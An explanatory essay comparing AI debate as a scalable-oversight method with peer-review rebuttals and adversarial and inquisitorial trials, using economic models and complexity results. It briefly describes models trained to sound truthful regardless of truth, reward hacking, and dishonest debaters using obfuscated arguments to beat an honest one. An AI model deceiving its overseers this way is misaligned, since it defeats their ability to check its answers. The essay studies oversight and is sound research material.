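# Does hearing both sides lead judges to the truth? Evidence from peer review, courts and AI debate

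## Three settings in which a judge hears both sides

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is correct. The method relies on the assumption that a judge who hears an argument and then the reply to it ends up closer to the truth. People make the same assumption about courtrooms and scientific peer review. All three settings offer evidence on it, but they differ in who judges, who replies and whether anyone finds out the right answer.

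### AI debate and the problem it addresses

Companies train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. This depends on raters who can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot do this, training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot say whether the report is right, and so cannot give the model useful feedback.

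Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to get the missing help from a second AI system. Their game has five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each system learns to maximise its chance of winning.

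Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans toward Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard two facts that were not in the opening answers.

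The reward for winning matters because Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the training signal. After training, a system can state its answer at step 2 without a debate, and the hope is that it has learned to give answers it could defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a training run of this sort on mathematics problems, in which one model writes solutions, another criticises them, and a weaker model that is not being trained decides who wins. Such training is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

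Most debate experiments don't train the debaters. The researchers instruct existing models to argue, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Formats vary. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses simultaneous turns. In each of three rounds, both debaters write at once, seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. With alternating turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument, and nobody answers the second speaker's final one. Michael and colleagues use simultaneous openings and alternating turns afterwards. Their judge states a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, and chooses when to stop. A debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so raising one debater's score lowers the other's.

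Researchers also have to make the judge weaker than the debaters, and have done so in two ways. Both Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues ask questions about a short story that only the debaters can read; the judge sees just the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a less capable model. The second arrangement is closer to the situation that worries people, since a future supervisor may have all the documents and still not understand them. In both arrangements, the experimenters know the correct answer independently of the judge.

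Usually the experimenters assign the sides, one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use proposer-critic debate instead. One model offers an answer of its own, and another says whether it agrees and why, so that neither has to defend something it would reject. (Some researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. Those have no judge, and they are a different subject.)

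### Consultancy as the comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to test whether the opponent matters. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge had as much text to read in each round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the expert may be arguing for a falsehood and the rater cannot check.

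Kenton and colleagues concede that this is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer so often. They therefore add two comparisons. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use AI models. In direct answering, the judge hears no argument at all. Beating consultancy but not direct answering would be a much smaller achievement for a protocol than beating both, because it would mean sparing the judge a misleading adviser without providing useful information.

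### Rebuttals and trials

Scientists who submit a paper to a machine-learning conference can usually answer their reviewers before the decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the whole exchange, even for rejected papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to five reviewers typically read each submission, list its strengths and weaknesses and give it numerical scores. The submission's authors then post a rebuttal, and the reviewers may revise their scores. In the current cycle, ICLR gave authors two weeks, from October 29 to November 11, 2026, to reply and revise the paper. The reviewers and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, then conferred in private. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) limited its 2026 exchange to a rebuttal, a follow-up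 by the reviewer and a follow-up by the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. ICML also asked reviewers to explain at the end whether the rebuttal had changed their evaluation.

In adversarial procedure, the parties gather evidence before the trial and present it to a judge who is mainly passive. A Gresham College lecture (2023) describes the English version, in which the parties decide which witnesses to call and each side's lawyer has the right to question the other side's witnesses (cross-examination). The side that called a witness may then re-examine them to repair damage done in cross-examination. Judges can also ask questions, but asking too many would turn them into advocates. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India among countries with adversarial systems.

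In inquisitorial procedure, which prevails in France, Italy and much of Latin America, the judge directs the gathering of evidence and the questioning. Kötz (2003) describes a German civil hearing in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*. The court invites the witness to tell the story without undue interruption, then asks questions to test and clarify it. The lawyers ask their questions only after that, and they usually ask few, partly because a long examination might suggest that the court had not done its job. The court also selects any expert witness, who owes loyalty to the court and not to a party.

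Damaška (2018), in *Adversary System*, treats the adversarial trial (a regulated contest) and the inquisitorial trial (an official inquiry) as types that actual courts fit imperfectly. He notes that continental countries have adopted many adversarial features. Kötz thinks the word "inquisitorial" is misleading for German civil cases, where the parties still decide which facts to allege and which witnesses to name, and the court may not look further. In criminal cases, however, a continental judge can disregard a confession and bring in independent evidence.

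### Where the settings differ

| | AI debate | Peer review with rebuttal | Adversarial trial | Inquisitorial trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | A person or a weaker AI model | The reviewers, whose scores inform the decision | A judge or a jury | One or more judges |
| Has the judge already committed to a view? | No, though some experiments ask for a first opinion | Yes, in writing and with a score | No; the judge should stay neutral until the end | Not formally, but the judge has led the inquiry |
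| Who holds the evidence? | The debaters, or both sides equally, depending on the experiment | The authors; reviewers see what the paper reports | The parties | The court, though in German civil cases the parties supply the facts |
| Is an opponent present? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in a smaller role |
| Does anyone learn the truth? | Yes in experiments; often not in the intended use | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

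Peer review differs from the other two settings because the reviewer is both judge and critic, and the rebuttal answers the reviewer's own objections. Accepting the rebuttal means admitting a mistake, or at least an oversight, so a reviewer has a reason to resist it that a juror does not have. The rebuttal also comes from people who want the paper accepted, and no one has the job of showing the reviewer where it goes wrong, although other reviewers can read the exchange and, at ICLR, any member of the public with an account can comment on it. That makes a rebuttal more like consultancy than debate. Reviewers' commitment to their objections may make them change their minds too little, while the lack of an opposing advocate may make them change their minds too much, and a record of scores cannot separate these effects.

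The last row of the table limits the evidence more than any other. A verdict normally ends a case, and there is no answer key to check it against. Kötz observes that a civil court sometimes has to give a judgment that is known not to be the whole truth, because the evidence was imperfect or a party withheld it. The problem is worse in peer review, because reviewers score significance and originality as well as soundness, and there may be no correct score for significance.

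### What a reply might change

People who ask whether rebuttals or debates "work" may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether a reply changes the verdict. Anyone with a record of verdicts from before and after the reply can answer it, and conferences have tens of thousands of these verdicts.

Another question is whether the reply moves the verdict toward the truth. A reviewer who raises a score from 5 to 6 after a rebuttal may have understood the paper better or may have given way to a confident author, and the two cases look the same in the record. We can distinguish them only where the right answer is known, which in practice means in an experiment.

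The remaining question is whether people change what they say when they expect a reply. Michael and colleagues expect that AI systems trained to win debates will learn not to make claims that an opponent could convincingly refute. If that worked perfectly, there would be few false claims left to refute, and the replies might change hardly any verdicts. Someone who only compared verdicts before and after the replies would conclude that replies were useless. To detect the effect, a researcher has to compare speakers who expect a reply with speakers who do not. The effect of expecting a reply is the most important question for debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, because the trained system will often answer without an opponent present.

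### Counting corrected and overturned verdicts

Whether verdicts move toward the truth is a matter of simple accounting. Let *p* be the judge's initial accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right before the exchange. Let *a* be the correction rate, the share of initially wrong verdicts that the exchange turns right, and *b* the overturning rate, the share of initially right verdicts that it turns wrong. The exchange then adds (1 − *p*)*a* right verdicts and destroys *pb* of them:

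gain in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Of 100 verdicts with *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the exchange corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones and overturns 6 of the 60 right ones. This changes 18% of the verdicts and raises accuracy from 60% to 66%. If *b* is 0.2 instead, the exchange still corrects 12 verdicts but also overturns 12, so 24% of the verdicts change and accuracy stays at 60%. Because more changes can come with less improvement, the number of changed scores at a conference is weak evidence of whether rebuttals help.

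The formula also shows that the more accurate a judge is at the start, the higher the ratio of corrections to overturnings must be for the exchange to help. The gain is positive only if *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). To keep accuracy from falling, the correction rate must be at least one and a half times the overturning rate at *p* = 0.6, and at least nine times at *p* = 0.9. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the first judge gained 6 points, but a judge who starts at 90% loses 6. (A better judge may be harder to mislead, so the rates need not stay the same.) If replies sway a judge equally often in both directions, so that *a* = *b*, the judge loses accuracy whenever *p* is above one half.

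Few experiments report *a* and *b* separately. Many compare judges who saw a debate with judges who did not, which gives only the net gain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for a verdict before and after the debate. They also ensure that about half the judges begin with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, so that there are enough of each to measure both corrections and overturnings. This also keeps initial accuracy near one half in much of the experiment, where the gain is about (*a* − *b*)/2 and debate raises accuracy if *a* exceeds *b*. With the same two rates, debate could lower the accuracy of judges who already knew more.

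## The view that opposed advocates bring out the truth

People who trust opposed advocates expect an exchange of arguments to correct many wrong verdicts and overturn few right ones. They reason that a false claim has a flaw, and that an opponent who wants to win has good reason to find it and show it to the judge. An opponent who attacks a true claim has fewer flaws to find. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have each made a version of this argument, and the economists and computer scientists are more exact about when it holds.

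### Advocates in the courtroom

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended the adversary system with an argument about how judges think. Freedman quotes the central passage in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. Fuller argued that a judge needs a tentative theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant, and usually picks a familiar one. If a man with heavy debts reports a fire, the judge starts to suspect insurance fraud. From then on, the judge pays less attention to whatever doesn't fit. Fuller did not blame this on laziness or prejudice, since even a careful judge has to start with some theory. His remedy was to have two advocates keep two theories in front of the judge until both advocates have finished. A joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools adopted the argument in 1958.

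Freedman, a scholar of lawyers' ethics, thinks the inquisitorial judge has this same problem, because in practice that judge starts from a file that the police compiled. Freedman cites Bostjan Zupancic, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana. Zupancic concluded that a magistrate whose file holds only a police report and a prosecutor's request cannot begin from the presumption of innocence, because the file already supplies a hypothesis of guilt to verify. This is one clerk's experience in one Yugoslav court, but it matches the mechanism Fuller described.

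Freedman's own argument is about the advocates' effort. A partisan lawyer has a reason to look for everything that helps one side, so having a lawyer on each side makes it most likely that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out". Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, quote these words as the claim they set out to test in a laboratory. Either Freedman's argument or Fuller's could be right even if the other is wrong, because the quality of the evidence a judge receives is separate from whether the judge considers it with an open mind.

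The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He reasoned that the side that calls a witness brings out only what helps its case, and the opposing lawyer can then bring out the rest of what the witness knows. Wigmore admitted that lawyers often abuse cross-examination, and compared its place in the common law to that of torture in medieval continental procedure, but he thought it was valuable despite the abuses.

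Epstein, in *Cross-Examination*, found 483 hits for Wigmore's phrase when he searched American state and federal cases in January 2007. The US Supreme Court quoted it in 1970. These numbers show how widely judges share Wigmore's belief, which is a different matter from its being true. The history that Epstein takes from the legal historian John Langbein is more informative. English courts came to accept cross-examination by the defence in ordinary criminal trials in the 1730s. At the time, the authorities paid bounties for testimony that led to felony convictions and relied on accomplices to convict gangs. Witnesses therefore had strong motives to lie, and cross-examination was the courts' answer to them. (Economists have since modelled when such questioning would expose a lie.)

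### Evidence that people can withhold but not forge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a document but cannot produce a false one. Whether competition is necessary or sufficient then depends on the judge.

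In an example with invented numbers, a judge has to value a used car whose condition is equally likely to be any grade from 1 to 5. The seller has an inspection report that proves the grade, and wants a high valuation.

A sophisticated judge can learn the car's grade without an opponent. A seller whose car is grade 5 will show the report, so the judge takes silence to mean grade 4 or lower. That gives the seller of a grade 4 car a reason to show the report too, so that the judge doesn't mistake the car for a worse one. The same reasoning applies to grade 3 and then to grade 2, until silence can only mean grade 1. This works only if the judge knows that the seller has a report and what the seller's interests are.

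An unsophisticated judge draws no conclusion from a seller's silence and values the car at the average, grade 3. Sellers then show reports of grade 4 or 5 and hide reports of grade 1 or 2. The judge is wrong in two cases out of five, always in the seller's favour.

If a buyer who wants a low valuation also has a copy of the report, the buyer shows it whenever the grade is 1 or 2. The seller still shows it when the grade is 4 or 5. Nobody needs to show a 3, because the judge already assumes that grade when shown nothing, so even the unsophisticated judge now gets every case right.

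Suppose the judge is about to give a verdict that differs from the one the full evidence supports. If the parties' interests are directly opposed, one of them prefers the correct verdict and can obtain it by disclosing everything. So no wrong verdict can last while both parties hold all the evidence. The judge only has to decide correctly once all the evidence is disclosed, and does not have to see through either party's strategy.

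This is the most useful result for AI debate, where the judge is weak by design, but it holds only under demanding conditions. Milgrom and Roberts stress that when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition alone is not generally enough to bring out the truth. For example, two sellers who both want high valuations would both hide bad reports, and a buyer without copies could not reveal them.

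### Who should look for the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who should gather it, and why anyone would pay two partisans when one neutral investigator could search on both sides. They assume that pay can depend only on the decision. This makes it hard to reward a neutral investigator for searching, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other, and an investigator who finds both leads to the same decision as one who never searched.

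Suppose that a search on either side costs 1 and finds evidence 40% of the time, and that a neutral investigator earns a bonus if the evidence changes the status quo. Searching on one side gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching on both gives 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because finding evidence on both sides leaves the status quo in place. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to make it worthwhile. With a bonus of 12.5, the investigator earns 6 on average for work that costs 2.

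Two advocates are much cheaper than one neutral investigator. Each advocate earns a bonus only if the decision goes that advocate's way. This happens 24% of the time if both search, and never for an advocate who finds nothing. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make both search, and together they earn 2 on average, exactly the cost of the work. If searches succeed more than half the time, a second search lowers the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind will induce it. Paying for an unchanged status quo wouldn't help either, because the investigator could get that result without searching.

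The advantage of opposed advocates depends on how one can pay people. An employer who could observe the search for information and pay for it directly would have less need of partisans. Palumbo (2000) argues in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* that when a decision-maker has high discretion and preferences that cannot be observed, the interested parties must gather the information.

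In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compares an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who relies on what the parties choose to report. Shin finds the second, adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. This is because improvements in a party's information have increasing returns, unlike improvements in the arbitrator's.

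A simplified case shows how this can happen. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the claimant can prove it 80% of the time, and if it is false, the defendant can disprove it 40% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates finds the proof 60% of the time, the average of those two rates. The arbitrator otherwise tosses a coin, and so is right in 80% of cases overall.

When neither side proves anything, the arbitrator who relies on the parties rules against the claimant, because the claimant would usually have proof of a true claim. All the false claims fail and 80% of the true ones succeed, so the arbitrator is right in 90% of cases. The claimant's good information helps both by producing proof and by making a lack of proof evidence against the claim. If the claimant could find proof only 40% of the time, the arbitrator would be right in 70% of cases, and the figure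 would still be 70% if the claimant could never find any. The investigating arbitrator, by contrast, gains 5 points of accuracy for every 10 points of information.

In this simplified case, the advantage disappears if both parties are equally well informed, as two copies of one AI model may nearly be. The arbitrator must also know which party is better informed, so the argument requires a more capable judge than Milgrom and Roberts's does when both parties hold the evidence. Experimenters have tested Shin's prediction in the laboratory.

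### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues base their case for AI debate on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, a system that has learned to win will open with the truth, since a lie would lose to a good reply. Unlike lawyers, the two systems have no clients to defend, and they may give the same answer.

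To find out how much a limited judge could learn in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as a stand-in for what is feasible. For a question 100 symbols long, a program that takes the square of the length needs 10,000 steps, while one whose running time doubles with every symbol needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to complete.

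A judge who works alone can settle only the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer, the class P. If one system, Alice, may first show the judge a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. These make up the class NP. If a second system, Bob, may reply, the judge can test claims that no single solution proves. Alice wins if there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* that Bob could make, the judge *H* still accepts her answer to the question *q*:

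∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes tasks that take exponentially many steps, because a computer can reuse its memory. To count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, for example, a program needs to store little more than the current number and a running total.

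The proof is short because theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can take this alternating form. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is the best, since that depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. But the novice can watch two champions play the game out and count the score. One path through the tree is informative about the whole tree if both players choose their moves well.

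### A false count narrowed to one number

Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes to show how this works. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At every turn, she must split the disputed range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

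| Disputed range | Alice's total | Alice's split | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up to the total above it, and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Hiding the extra prime somewhere else would not have saved her, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its two halves must also be wrong, and Bob can always follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count at every turn, and Bob could not have won.

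Doubling the range adds only one turn. A dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 splits, and the judge would still test only one number. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE. Still, the results show that a judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle, if the debaters are strong enough and the question can be narrowed in this way.

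### Doubly-efficient debate

Being strong enough can take a lot of computing power. Alice can't defend the true number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ unless she knows it, along with the number in every half that Bob disputes. Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. With real systems, an honest debater might run out of computing power before establishing the truth, and then lose to a liar.

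Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set a stricter standard in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). The honest debater must win with little more work than solving the problem alone would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T*. The number of human judgements must also stay constant however long the problem is.

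The simplest of their protocols has three steps:

1. One debater writes out all the working that led to the answer.
2. The other names one step as a mistake.
3. The judge reads only that step and the parts of the working it depends on. If the step is correct, the first debater wins; otherwise the second does.

The debate protocol is meant for tasks like drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but having experts read every training example in full would be too expensive. A person would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

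People do not always agree on a judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to judgements that vary at random. They imagine a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other debater objects, human raters assess the methods, and the first debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

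This works only if small errors in such estimates have small effects on the final answer. An average meets this condition because a few wrong responses barely change it. The method would not work for finding whether the number of "yes" responses is odd or even, since one wrong response reverses the result. The protocol requires more human judgements when the answer is more sensitive to errors. The guarantee is also weaker than in the case without randomness, because it is only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote can raise that figure.

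Brown-Cohen and colleagues have closed one gap in the original argument, but they assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that there is a written argument people could in principle check from beginning to end. For problems without such an argument, a dishonest debater may be able to produce, with little computation, a false argument that would take the honest debater exponentially long to refute (an obfuscated argument). It is not yet known how far the method can tolerate human judgements that are wrong on some questions.

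### What the arguments take for granted

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew at every turn which half was false. If he had guessed at each of the four splits, and Alice had kept her error in one half each time, his chance of finding it would have been 1/16. With 100 splits, it would have been about 1 in 10³⁰. To expose a flaw, an opponent who wants to win must also know where it is or be able to find it.

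The same is true in court. Freedman cites research published in 1977 reporting that defence lawyers in France, Italy and Germany rarely did their own investigating and often passed on the name of a helpful witness without interviewing the witness first. In the few cases where they were active, trials became much more searching. Some legal theorists want the judge to step in if one advocate is weak, as a government might correct a failing market. Others would rather find a better advocate. *Adversary System* describes the disagreement over how far a judge can step in before the parties lose their incentive to work hard.

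Debate also needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never shown. They tested a debate in which two AI systems argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, could not see the image, but the debaters took turns revealing one pixel each. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, which is close to what Milgrom and Roberts assume. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates with six pixels. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit at the start and so could change its claim during the debate.

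Courts come close to this condition with documents, but less close with testimony, because a witness can invent things. So Wigmore's claim matters a great deal to the legal version of the argument. If cross-examination does not expose invented testimony, competition between the parties may just give the judge lies from both sides.

Finally, the dispute has to end in a step that the judge can verify, though this need not require expertise. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to a single inference. A judge may be able to see that a conclusion follows from three agreed premises without understanding the terms in them. But Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debater who opens with a popular falsehood might then still be believed after a sound refutation.

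Some questions may have no such last step. If a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, refuting one of them does little to show whether the conclusion is true. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. They add that this needs testing, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

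Fuller (1978) saw a related limit. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* describes a court that finds a railway negligent for failing to build an underpass at one crossing. That crossing is no different from the others on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, for example in blasting accidents, than it saved. Even if both sides argued well and the court weighed every fact about the crossing correctly, the decision would still be bad for the railway as a whole. Fuller thought that nearly all disputes have some wider effects of this kind, and that adjudication becomes unsuitable when those effects predominate. Debaters who narrow a broad policy question to one checkable point could make the same mistake.

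## The view that contest rewards advocacy more than truth

Critics of contest agree that an opponent who wants to win will look for flaws. But the same wish gives advocates a reason to hide flaws in their own case and invent them in the other side's. When two advocates argue for opposite answers, one of them always gains if the judge gets it wrong. If that advocate is more skilful or better funded, an exchange of arguments may overturn as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

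### Lawyers whose job is to win

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, argued in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the American adversary system "rates truth too low". A lawyer's job is to win without breaking the rules. In many trials the truth would make one client lose, so that client's lawyer works to keep the court from finding it. The lawyer might make an honest witness look unreliable, or keep quiet about a damaging document that nobody has requested. The judge, who knows less about the case than either lawyer, can do little about this. Frankel pointed out that historians and medical researchers also need to establish facts but don't appoint opposing advocates to do it.

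Frankel's complaint is compatible with Milgrom and Roberts's proof, which requires that both parties hold all the evidence and that nobody can forge any. A document that only one side knows about violates the first condition, and a witness who distorts the truth violates the second. Frankel wanted to restore the first condition with a rule requiring lawyers to tell the court and the other side about important evidence, even if it hurt their client, unless a legal privilege protected it.

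In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the legal historian John Langbein focused on witnesses and experts. American lawyers rehearse testimony with their witnesses before trial, which influences what the witnesses remember and how they tell it before the other side can question them. German lawyers name witnesses but seldom talk to them beforehand, because German judges distrust a witness whom a lawyer has prepared. American parties also choose and pay their own experts. Langbein reported that trial lawyers call these experts "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune.

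Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 with an article whose subtitle asked for "more details and fewer generalities". They objected that Langbein had compared German judges as the rules intend them to work with American lawyers at their worst. The objection is fair, because a judge who runs the inquiry can also be lazy, overworked or too quick to settle on a theory, as Fuller feared. But it doesn't answer Langbein's criticisms of coaching and paid experts, which don't depend on the comparison with Germany. Neither article measured how often either country's courts got the facts right.

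### Two extremes or an average

Even if nobody lies, each side shows the judge the evidence that helps it most. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat this as a statistical problem. In their model, an adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the two parties' most favourable pieces of evidence, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information but the inquisitorial court is neutral, and Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither system is always better.

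Suppose a court has to estimate the size of a loss from ten pieces of evidence, each a number that may be too high or too low. The claimant shows the highest, the defendant shows the lowest, and the adversarial judge takes the midpoint. The inquisitorial judge sees all ten and takes the mean. Both methods are right on average, so the better one has the smaller variance (the average squared error).

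If every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the midpoint of the highest and lowest of ten numbers has a variance of 1/264, and the mean of all ten has a variance of 1/120. The adversarial judge does better despite seeing only two of the ten numbers, because the evidence has hard limits. The highest number is usually close to 1 and the lowest close to 0, so their midpoint is usually close to the true value of 0.5.

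The ranking reverses if the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has no hard limits. The highest number may then be far too high without the lowest being equally far too low to offset it. The variance of the midpoint is about 0.19 times that of a single piece of evidence, compared with 0.10 for the mean. The adversarial court could still be more accurate if the parties found evidence more easily than the judge. An inquisitorial judge who could gather only five pieces would have a variance of 0.20, slightly worse than the midpoint of the parties' ten.

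So partisan selection does not necessarily mislead a judge. It does the most damage when extreme evidence is unrepresentative, as expert opinion often is. Suppose that 18 of 20 experts think a drug is safe and two think it is harmful. If each side hires one expert who agrees with it, the judge hears one opinion for and one against, just as if the experts had split ten to ten. This false balance arises even if both experts are sincere and well qualified.

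Experts also tend to favour the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on sex offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73% of the time.

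Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides, so their experiment doesn't capture the effect of lawyers choosing their own. In a real case, a lawyer can look for an expert who already favors their side, and the drift adds to that bias. Both biases push each expert toward the side that hired them, so a judge who settles on a position midway between the two may still get a reasonable answer, but one who simply believes the more impressive expert will not.

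### When one side has more to spend

The midpoint also depends on how much each side searches. Suppose again that every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but the claimant can look at 20 pieces of evidence and the defendant at only four. On average, the claimant's best number is 0.95 and the defendant's is 0.20. The midpoint is then 0.58 instead of 0.5, and the judge can correct for this only by knowing how much each side searched. The mean of all 24 numbers would still be 0.5 on average.

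The economist Gordon Tullock thought that much of what the parties spend is worse than wasted. His *Trials on Trial* (1980) illustrates this with a rough calculation using made-up figures. Suppose each side supplies 45% of the effort in an American trial and the court supplies 10%. One side is in the wrong, so 45% of the effort goes into misleading the court. If an inquisitorial court supplied 90% of the effort and each party 5%, only 5% would go into misleading it. Tullock assumes that the wrong side's effort always misleads. Shin's model is a partial reply, because a judge can learn something from a well-informed party's failure to produce proof.

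Tullock's general theory of contests shows how the two sides' spending can cancel out. Suppose a lawsuit is worth $100,000 to each side, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Once both spend $25,000, neither can gain by changing its budget, because another dollar would add no more than a dollar to its expected winnings. Each side then has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if each had spent one dollar, but together they have spent $50,000, half of what the lawsuit is worth.

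Being right can help a side win such a contest. If each dollar goes three times as far for the side that is right, that side wins 75% of the time when the stakes are equal. Both sides then spend the same amount, and most of that money is wasted. But if the side that is wrong has three times as much to lose, it will spend three times as much, which cancels the other side's advantage and lowers that side's chance of winning to 50%.

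*Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) applies a model of this kind to the choice between legal systems, which it treats as a matter of degree. Parties spend less if the judge gives more weight to evidence the court has found itself, or examines their arguments more closely. In the contest above, if the court's own inquiry decided half the outcome, each side would spend $12,500 instead of $25,000. A judge who takes part in gathering evidence can also tell the parties early which questions matter, so they don't have to prepare evidence on everything that might come up.

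Parisi doesn't conclude that courts should be fully inquisitorial. In his model, the parties should have more control when a case matters more to the public and when the judge scrutinises their evidence well, and less when litigation is expensive or when the court is good at finding evidence. Richard Posner defended the adversarial system against Tullock in 1988. He argued that the people who bear the costs and get the benefits of a lawsuit should shape it, and doubted that giving judges more power would improve the results.

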